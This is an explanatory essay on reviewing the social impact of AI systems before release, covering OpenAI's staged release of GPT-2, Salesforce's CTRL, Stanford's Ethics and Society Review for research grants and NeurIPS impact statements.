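# Reviewing the Ethics and Social Impact of AI Systems Before Release

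## What a review before release is, and how to tell whether it worked

A societal impact review examines how an AI system may affect groups, institutions or society at large, beyond its direct users and the participants in research on it. Reviewers might consider how a chatbot will affect homework, whether a hiring tool will keep older applicants out of work, or how much electricity a model will use. Some funders, companies and governments withhold money, approval or access until the review is complete. In other cases, the developer releases the system first, and society relies on after-the-fact guidance, meaning advice, rules or repairs that come once the system is in general use.

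The reviewers may be the developer's own staff, outside academics or officials. They may also include domain stakeholders, who are people that work in, depend on or are affected by the field where the system will be used, such as teachers, clinicians or patients. Reviewers often present their findings in an impact assessment, a structured written account of the system's likely effects and the planned measures against harm.

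Reviewers have no settled list of effects to examine. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses seven headings: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A developer can often check these before anyone builds a product on the model. Effects on trust or inequality depend on where and how people use the system, so the paper leaves them out. A review that covers only the seven headings therefore misses many of the effects a system can have on society.

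### Two neighbouring kinds of review

Researchers in the US who study people generally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research participants. The *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), requires a board to find that the risks to subjects are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

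The scope of this exclusion is debatable. SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on research ethics, argued in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that boards should protect some people outside a study when the harm to them is direct. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The results could stigmatise the families, and a board may ask for a different design to prevent that. The results might also lead authorities to put such families under surveillance, but the committee considered this too speculative for a board to weigh.

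Most of what a societal impact review examines is on the other side of that line. An IRB could ask whether pupils in a trial of a tutoring chatbot understood what they had agreed to, but not what would happen to teaching if every school bought one. SACHRP noted that research on data that identifies nobody falls outside human-subjects review. A team that trains a model on such data may therefore never come before a board.

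Tests for dangerous capabilities are another separate matter. They check whether a model can, for instance, give useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Concern about harm to society motivates these tests, but they examine only the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguished three layers of evaluation, which are capability, human interaction and systemic impact, and illustrated them with misinformation. A capability test can establish that a model tends to produce false statements. Research on human interaction is needed to learn whether readers believe them, which depends on who the readers are and how the product labels its output. Research on systemic impact examines whether public trust in the news suffers, which depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers. The team surveyed the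 evaluations available in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer.

### Where a gate can sit

A gate is a point at which someone withholds money, approval or access until a review is complete. The earliest gate is at funding, where a funder can withhold a grant until the researchers have dealt with the likely social effects of their work. Stanford University does this through its Ethics and Society Review, which covers issues that an IRB must not consider. The design is easy to change at this stage, but there is no system to test yet, so reviewers have to rely on a plan and their own foresight.

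At deployment, reviewers can try out the actual system. A company's release committee can withhold approval for a launch, or a public authority can keep a tool out of a particular service. By then, though, the developer has spent the development money and may have promised a release date.

A gate on access releases the system to some people and keeps others out. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) described the usual technical means in *How to design an AI ethics board*. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers it through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests. The developer can then check who the customers are and cut them off if necessary. Giving vetted users capabilities that are withheld from the public is called trusted access.

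A review is only guidance if the company is free to ignore the reviewers, even when their advice arrives well before a launch. To act as a gate, the review must be able to hold up the release. Schuett and colleagues treat the choice between a board that only advises the directors and one that can veto or delay a release as basic to the design of a company ethics board. They mention Axon, the maker of the Taser, which was able to announce plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned in 2022 after the announcement.

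### From closed to open release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a system in six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | More at each step | Whether and when to take the next step |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Monitoring, filters, withdrawal of access |
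| API | Requests from their own software, sometimes further training of the model | The same, plus limits on the rate of use |
| Downloadable | The weights, i.e. the numbers that make up the trained model | Very little; users can disable the filters |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Very little |

Unlike the other five items in this list, which are points on the range, staged release is a way of moving along it. It means releasing a system in steps, each wider or more capable than the last, with a decision between steps. The steps can follow model size, as when OpenAI published the smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 first, in 2019. They can follow features. OpenAI's original API for GPT-3 allowed only queries, and a developer can add functions such as further training later. The steps can also follow user groups, starting with researchers, then paying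 customers, then the public.

A sector-first release is a staged release that starts with users in one field, such as schools or hospitals. The developer or a regulator chooses the field after assessing the risks there. Limited release is the broader term for any release to only a chosen set of users, whether or not anyone plans to widen it. General availability is the final stage, when any ordinary customer can use the system.

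Definitions of staged release differ on whether each step must depend on evidence from the previous ones. Solaiman describes steps over a predetermined period, during which the developer studies the risks. Schuett and colleagues say larger models should follow only if no meaningful misuse of the smaller ones has appeared. Under their definition, a release that continues on schedule regardless of the findings would not count as staged.

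A staged release also depends on keeping the model's weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion to hosted use before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after hosted use began. After a leak, a developer can still shut off the hosted model but can't recall copies on other people's machines.

The formal level of release also doesn't determine how many people can use a system. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight specialised processors, at a cost of $200,000 or more. A closed model with a free chat window can reach far more people, including malicious ones with few technical skills. *Beyond Release* also points out that limited releases require someone to decide who qualifies, and that a developer that admits only people in the fields it considers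 a priority may shut out contributions it did not foresee.

### Four questions about the evidence

That a review took place is weak evidence that it did any good. For any given case there are four things to establish:

1. Was the review carried out?
2. Did it change the design or the release?
3. Did harm fall?
4. Did it fall more than after-the-fact guidance would have achieved?

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a developer reviewed a system at all. Reuel and colleagues scored published evaluations from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for third parties, and developers' reporting on bias and environmental cost had declined over time. One developer told them that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces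 us". These scores measure disclosure, so a company that tested a model thoroughly but published nothing would look the same as one that had not tested it.

To show that a review changed something, one needs the version the reviewers saw, the version that shipped, and a record that ties the difference to their findings. The record is necessary because developers fix many faults without prompting. This evidence can also miss a review's effect. If a team drops a risky feature beforehand because it expects a strict review, that change won't appear in the comparison.

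Harm is even harder to measure, partly because of selection. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkiller. Doctors tend to prescribe them to patients already at risk of gastrointestinal bleeding, so the drugs can appear to cause bleeding that the patients were prone to anyway. Developers likewise hold back the systems that worry them most, so a simple comparison of restricted systems with freely released ones could make restriction look harmful. Volunteering can bias the result in the opposite direction, because a hospital that offers to pilot a new tool may have better supervision than the hospitals that buy it later.

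The other obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the review. If a developer withholds a model, or alters it before release, nobody sees the harm the original version would have done. A randomised roll-out can supply a comparison group, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend such experiments, but they warn that effects in a small trial may disappear once everyone adopts the technology. For example, a worker who writes faster with an AI system has an advantage only until colleagues use one too. Assessments made after release draw on real use, but they rarely establish cause because so much else changes at the same time. According to Weidinger and colleagues, their evidence also arrives too late to guide development or prevent the harm.

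That last point is the main argument for reviewing early, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. Compared with fixing a fault quickly after release, a prior review prevents the harm that occurs before the fix, plus any harm the fix cannot undo. This benefit may be small for a visible fault in a hosted chatbot, which the developer can correct for every user at once, and delay has its own drawbacks, since people go without the system's benefits or turn to another product. The benefit is likely to be much larger for harms that take years to show, or for models with downloadable weights.

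### What a pilot can detect

Many reviews rest on a pilot, a trial with a small group of users before wider release. Simple arithmetic shows how much reassurance a clean result can give. Suppose that a harm strikes each user with probability *p*. One user escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* users escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Hence:

P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

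If a harm affects 1 user in 100,000, a pilot of 10,000 people has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000) of showing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 users. But among 100 million users, the expected number of cases is 1,000.

| Rate of harm | Chance of at least one case among 10,000 users | Users needed for a 95% chance | Expected cases among 100 million users |
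|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | About 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | About 3 million | 100 |

Medical researchers use the same calculation in reverse. For trials that record no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate at 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants. A pilot that records no harm among 10,000 users is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 cases among 100 million people.

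The formula holds only if cases are independent, meaning that harm to one user doesn't change the chance of harm to another. Often they aren't. Suppose the 10,000 users are pupils in 400 classes of 25, and the harm affects either a whole class or nobody in it. If each pupil's risk is still 1 in 100,000, the pilot amounts to 400 independent trials, and the chance of seeing any case drops from 10% to 0.4%.

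The formula also uses the same risk for everyone. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each query to a model its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing a bad output. The chance of at least one bad output is then 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). If pilot users ask safer questions than the public will, their *p*ᵢ are lower, and the pilot makes the system look safer than it will be after release. Data from a beta test can narrow this gap, though the way people use the system keeps changing after launch.

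Someone also has to notice the harm. If only one victim in five reports it, the 10% chance falls to 2%. And if the harm is something that happens to people anyway, such as a mental health crisis, one extra case among 10,000 users won't stand out from the usual number.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial solution to the problem of scale. They put each test query to a model many times, estimated the probability of a forbidden answer, and found that the highest probability across the queries grew predictably as the number of queries increased. From 900 queries they could forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method works when a single output reveals the failure, as with instructions for making chlorine gas, but damage to a school or a labour market cannot be seen in any one answer.

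Pilots are far better at finding common faults, and faults in how a system fits into people's work. In a silent trial, a hospital can run a system on live cases without showing its output to the staff who make the decisions, and count its errors before they can affect a patient. Close observation can uncover problems that counting errors would miss. Weidinger and colleagues cite fieldwork in a police force, where researchers found that an AI system had amplified unfair discrimination once officers began to work with it.

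## GPT-2, 2019: a language model released in four steps

OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and released a much smaller version.

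GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Models have since become far more capable, and access to them is more restricted. In 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview first to defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI did not plan the four steps from the start. In February it called its decision an experiment and promised only to discuss it again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, as MIT Technology Review noted that August. Synced (2019) reported the final step on 5 November.

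| Date in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers set by training) | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | First version of a report, template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, stronger detector |

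OpenAI's early posts gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI reasoned that it could study how people used the smaller ones before deciding whether to release the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. It admitted from the start that other laboratories could reproduce the model.

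### The outside partners

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest models with outside researchers and eventually named four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect text from versions of the model that had been trained further.

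*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report, summarises the terms for partners. A partner could use the model only for approved research and had to update OpenAI every four weeks. It also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was heavily limited. The reviewers were outsiders, but OpenAI chose them and alone decided on each release.

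### How convincing was the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship.

For the first experiment in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), researchers threw out stories with obvious errors and kept the most convincing ones, as a propagandist with some time might. The appendix lists about 500 respondents for each of three model sizes. About 66% found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible, compared with around 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the rating of real Times articles.

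In the second experiment, no one hand-picked the stories. OpenAI generated 300 with each model, a program stripped out stray advertisements, and 200 people per model each read one story. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two larger models as a reason to release the largest.

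That gap was not statistically significant, but 200 readers per model is too few to show that the two models were equally convincing, and Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to show a difference. The largest model also produced more of the best stories, with 19 readers giving it full marks against 14 for the 774-million model. This matters because a propagandist can generate many stories and use only the best. OpenAI was also comparing the largest model with one it had already released. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

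CTEC's researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then fed the last sentence of the output back in three times. The outputs used the vocabulary of their sources, and an algorithm could sort them by ideology. They were not fully consistent, and one white supremacist text attacked Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. Under the three-layer framework that Weidinger and colleagues later set out, this was a test of capability, while Cornell's surveys examined human interaction. Neither could measure the effect of such text on politics or public trust.

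### Detection and the search for misuse

OpenAI tested whether software could tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text, where guessing would be right half the time. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93%, respectively, when the models chose each word from only the 40 most likely. A stronger detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time for the largest GPT-2.

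OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It would need such high accuracy because most text online came from people. Suppose that 1 post in 100 is synthetic and that a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. Among 10,000 posts, it flags 95 of the 100 synthetic ones, but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts are synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy, that share rises to 91%.

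A detector that misses most synthetic text can still be useful if it rarely mislabels human writing. In a small test by CTEC, the Grover detector caught only a few of the synthetic extremist texts but almost always identified human writing correctly. If it flagged even 1% or 2% of a network's posts, experts would have grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It divided potential abusers into people with few skills, people able to build a product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. It found talk of misuse in the forums, including a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could easily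 miss states and sophisticated criminals. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

### Replication before the final step

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released a model of the same size as the full GPT-2 in late August, about ten weeks before OpenAI released its own.

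In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000. The students had no experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a model that could both write news articles and detect synthetic ones, and collected web pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most standard tests. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect synthetic text.

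The students' inexperience makes the replication look easier than it was, because Google supplied the computing power and other researchers had published most of the code. Still, a spam business or a government could have afforded it.

A delay protects people only until someone else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI waited nearly nine months to release the full GPT-2 model, but the first public equivalent appeared after a little over six, so the protection ended then. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

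*R* changes with how much the developer publishes, whether people like Leahy hold back, and the price of computing. By May 2024, according to Willison (2024), anyone who rented a suitable server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

### CTRL: outside review, then full release

Salesforce, a business software company, took a different approach in September 2019 with CTRL, a language model of 1.63 billion parameters. Users could steer it with keywords that set the style or subject. Before releasing it, Salesforce sought advice from experts at the Partnership on AI, a body whose members include AI companies, and from outside members of its own Ethical Use Advisory Council. The research team also worked through misuse scenarios and considered questions such as how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story and which communities the technology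 might harm most.

Salesforce then released its own language model, CTRL, all at once. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) argued that voluntary moratoriums had historically been inadequate for technologies with many uses, and preferred outside review before release and monitoring afterwards. They asked users to follow a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and to email them about how they were using the model. In *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, Salesforce added that researchers need access to such tools to guard against their abuse, as in information security.

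Salesforce's review drew on more outside opinion before the first release than OpenAI's did, but its effect is harder to trace. Keskar and colleagues do not report what the reviewers recommended or whether they could have stopped the release. According to *ctrl*, a summary of the model's documentation by the software agency DEV.co, the developers filtered the training data and left out keywords for imitating Instagram and Twitter posts. These would be real design changes, but there is no evidence connecting them to the outside reviewers.

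### Objections and replies

Many academics disliked OpenAI's decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among language researchers as largely negative. One of their complaints was that OpenAI wanted publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the Keras software library, was among those who called the announcement a fear-mongering stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, but Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of no researchers who had seen the large model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised the alarmist headlines that followed, such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

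Jack Clark of OpenAI replied that the aim was partly to start a discussion about how to assess such risks and who should do it. The publicity also had a downside, since OpenAI itself attributed the forum talk about misusing GPT-2 to the media attention.

A second complaint was that secrecy favoured rich laboratories. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, told The Verge that academics were at a big disadvantage (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2019). In May, OpenAI responded by beginning to share models with partners and publishing about 250,000 sample outputs per model and setting. Outsiders could study these outputs, but only partners could experiment with the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that negotiating with each partner separately was slow, and that private sharing could hurt researchers with little computing power.

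Critics also disagreed with OpenAI about how the public learns to distrust fakes. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which he said does little harm because people know that photographs can be faked. On this view, open release speeds up that learning. The same magazine's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* countered that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people now relied on social media for the truth. Cornell's second survey suggests that eight months of warnings had not taught people much. Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story.

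### Did the delay reduce harm?

The evidence on the first of the four questions is strong, because OpenAI published a detailed account of its review. The effect on the release is also visible, since the public waited nearly nine months for the full model. But Solaiman and colleagues describe no change to the models themselves. OpenAI tested them for bias by reading at least 100 outputs per prompt and found, for example, that GPT-2 tended to describe "the criminal" as a man. It responded by publishing a model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits.

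No finding stopped any of the four releases. OpenAI said in August that misuse or a partner's results could change its plan for the largest model, but it named no threshold, so it is hard to know how bad the evidence would have had to be to change the plan.

The low level of observed misuse could mean that the delay kept a dangerous tool from abusers while others prepared, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that skilled abusers hid their work. The period after August is a somewhat better test, because by September anyone could download both the Brown replica and CTRL. By November, OpenAI still had no evidence that people who discussed misuse had acted on it, and it concluded that less skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. This favours the view that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger from these abusers, although the period lasted only a few weeks and the monitoring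 could reveal little about states.

If the danger had been real, guidance issued after release would have been a poor substitute for withholding the model, since anyone could already have downloaded the weights. But OpenAI could have published the model card and warned the public without withholding anything. The delay gave researchers about six months to work on detection before a public equivalent appeared. It also influenced other developers. Grover's developers and Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, held back their larger models in 2019, and OpenAI reported that both had explicitly adopted a similar approach.

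## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review as a condition of research grants

Stanford University reviews some AI projects before the researchers receive the money to start, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 when it began to consider how to release it. Since 2020, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds research across the university, has withheld grants until applicants complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). A panel of professors works through the project's risks to society with the applicants.

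The idea for the Ethics and Society Review grew out of a rejected grant application. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalled an email about it from the philosopher Debra Satz, who remarked that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Many AI projects never go before an IRB, but their researchers still need funding, so Bernstein, Satz and two colleagues made the review a condition of receiving it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, argue that voluntary checklists reach only the researchers who choose to use them. Conferences can require everyone to write about ethics, but by then researchers have already chosen their data, models and tests.

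### From statement to grant

1. Applicants attach a statement to their proposal, often about a page long. In one part they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the other they set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions by which they will follow them.
2. HAI reviews all the proposals for academic merit and forwards only those it wants to fund.
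3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a complementary background. They write comments and score their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned). The researchers see the comments but not the scores.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. It clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond.
5. Those applicants revise their plans or explain them, by email or in a meeting. The panellists comment on the response, and the exchange can go through several rounds.
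6. The panel sends HAI its recommendation. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money.

The organisers added the part about principles and design because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. In a later template, Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, applicants give a risk, a principle and a commitment. For example, the risk might be that an employer uses a new sensing algorithm to monitor staff. The principle could be that the people being sensed should have control, and the researchers could commit to keeping all the data on the user's own device.

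The panel can delay a grant and recommend against it, but cannot veto it. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides. HAI can refuse to fund a project, which limits the researchers' control, although Margaret Levi, a political scientist and co-founder of the review, said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher".

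### How it differs from an IRB

The ESR operates alongside the IRB and covers the long-range effects that an IRB must leave aside.

| | IRB | Ethics and Society Review |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risks | People who take part in the study | Society, groups within it and other countries |
| When the harm would occur | During the research | After it, in products or public policy |
| Example | Fair pay for participants | Effects on wages and jobs |
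| What researchers cannot do without it | Collect data from participants | Receive the grant |
| Basis | Federal regulation | Agreement with the funder |
| Later checks | Researchers must report design changes, and approval expires | An annual update, planned in 2021 |

Researchers found the distinction hard to apply. In the first year, 14 of 35 statements for small grants raised matters that belonged to an IRB, such as participants' consent, and panellists sometimes did the same. David Magnus, a bioethicist and co-founder, described a project on wearable robots whose team had planned carefully for participants' safety but had not considered the privacy problems that might arise once people wore the robots outside the laboratory.

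The ESR fills a gap that is partly specific to the United States. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) compared the rules for research ethics committees in 22 countries. Eight countries require the committees to consider the implications for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it.

### A proposal for AI tutors

One of the large grants went to six professors from computer science, education and psychology who wanted to build AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the panel asked the professors about three matters.

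The panel asked whether schools might use the research to justify replacing teachers. The researchers had written that their tools would make teachers more effective, and would teach on their own only where no human was available. Panellists asked what in the design would make the system more useful as an aid to teachers than as a substitute for them. The researchers cited evidence that teaching was among the jobs least exposed to automation, and committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be present.

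Another concern was whose data the system would learn from. If most of it came from well-resourced schools, the tutor might work best for the pupils who needed it least. The team assigned this work to a member who specialised in inclusive education for marginalised communities, and promised to test whether the system worked for diverse groups.

The remaining question was about the algorithm's goal, because it might learn to maximise the number of students who kept studying. Suppose that an hour of extra help would raise one student's chance of staying from 60% to 80%, and another's from 20% to 25%. An algorithm that counts only how many students stay will give the hour to the first student, even though the second is far more likely to drop out. Students from poorer families drop out more often, so the system could neglect them even if nobody instructed it to. The researchers replied that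 they intended to study this problem as part of the project, and they committed to working with experts on educational equity throughout.

The panel accepted these answers, but some of the commitments are easier to check than others. An outsider could see whether the system needs a teacher in the room, and could ask for the results of the tests on different groups. The promise to work with experts is much vaguer, because the team could consult them and still keep the original goal. None of the commitments would bind a company that later used the published research to build a tutor and sold it as a replacement for teachers.

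The panel consisted of Stanford faculty. Bernstein and colleagues list nine departments that supplied members, including medicine, philosophy and sociology, but not education. They acknowledge that the absence of community stakeholders is an obvious limitation. In this case, the applicants had to provide most of the knowledge of schools.

### Weaker and stronger responses

The panel's review did not always change the technology. A team from medicine and electrical engineering proposed a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. The team recognised that oppressive employers could misuse the method, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team described how it would protect its own data, which did little to address later commercial use. It eventually agreed to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper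 from the project. These papers might influence other engineers, but an employer could ignore them.

A project on buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being changed more. Sarah Billington, the civil engineer who led it, told Stanford HAI that the reviewers worried about "Big Brother" monitoring of employees. Her team had already been discussing privacy but had not thought through how future employers in the building might misuse the sensors. After the review, the team began considering new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data, and expanded its research to cover how people want their data used.

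Sometimes neither the researchers nor the panel had an answer. One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While using the examples in the ESR template, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help. This led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

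### The first-year evaluation

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the researchers behind all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed proposals to respond to its concerns, and three of the seed proposals went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal, so the first year did not show whether HAI would reject a project it wanted to fund if the panel objected.

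Panellists noticed risks that applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that they cleared without asking for a response. Applicants wrote most often about unrepresentative data, while panellists most often raised harm to particular groups. Panellists gave less help with solutions, suggesting ways to reduce a risk only six times and a possible collaborator twice.

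Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 of the projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond to it. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those who had not needed to respond to the panel would repeat it only if a funder required it.

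The later journal version, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, kept the 58% figure and added a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. That interval fits 15 of 26 answers, so a few projects probably sent more than one. The interval accounts for chance but not for the 12 projects that never replied. If each of them had sent one answer reporting no influence, the share would have been about 40%.

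Interviews with 16 researchers give a better idea of what "influence" meant. Four named something concrete they had changed, which in one case was the main research question. Six were too early in their projects to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's concerns might have altered the project, but the team had already collected its data, so even a review at the funding stage came too late for some decisions.

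Some of the review's effect came before any panellist read anything. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use their technology because they did not want to be embarrassed by missing obvious harms.

All of this evidence comes from the researchers' own accounts. They knew the university wanted them to take ethics seriously, and they might apply for its money again. The interviewers came from outside the ESR and HAI faculty, which may have encouraged frankness, but the ESR's founders helped write the evaluation. Nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes or plans beforehand. The evaluation also had no comparison group of similar projects funded without a review, so the researchers might have made some of the changes anyway. A few interviewees had applied to HAI because of the ESR and may have been unusually receptive to it.

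The survey also left out the six large projects, where the panel had pressed hardest. The 58% figure therefore does not cover the tutoring commitments, although they are a documented change to a research plan.

### After the money arrives

A commitment can reduce harm only if researchers keep it. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask researchers for a short update in each project's annual grant report, including whether the project had changed in ways that called for more discussion. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported on the programme's first five years but gave no figures on how many commitments researchers had kept or how many had prevented harm.

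By then the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, for grants worth over $67 million. The reviews identified bias as a risk in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Loss of privacy came up in 45%, errors by the AI tool in 34%, exclusion of affected communities in 26% and mistakes by users in 23%. These figures reflect the concerns of applicants and panellists and don't show which harms later occurred or which ones the panels failed to foresee.

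The lack of follow-up is a general weakness of reviewing research in advance. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers ethics approval has become a formality to complete before they can begin. They recommend that reviewers also review research after it has taken place. At Stanford, that could mean asking the tutoring team for its test results before it received another grant.

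### NeurIPS: asking at publication

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried reviewing ethics at a later stage, when researchers submit papers. In 2020 it began requiring authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, and ethics experts examined papers that technical reviewers had flagged. Other conferences adopted parts of this approach. *Atomist or Holist* (2022) recounts that the computer vision conference CVPR adapted NeurIPS's guidelines in 2022 but only "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences for society.

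The statements were often weak. According to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), authors frequently emphasised the benefits of their work, perhaps because they expected peer reviewers to judge what they wrote. An author who describes a serious danger gives a reviewer a reason to object, and by that stage can do little except change the wording. Stanford's applicants also had a motive to play down risks, but they could still change their plans, and the panel could ask for more.

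In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included a question about negative effects on society, and introduced ethics guidelines. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that year's ethics review, the conference accepted several papers on condition of changes and rejected one on ethical grounds. The conference could therefore affect what it published, but these decisions don't show whether researchers changed how they worked.

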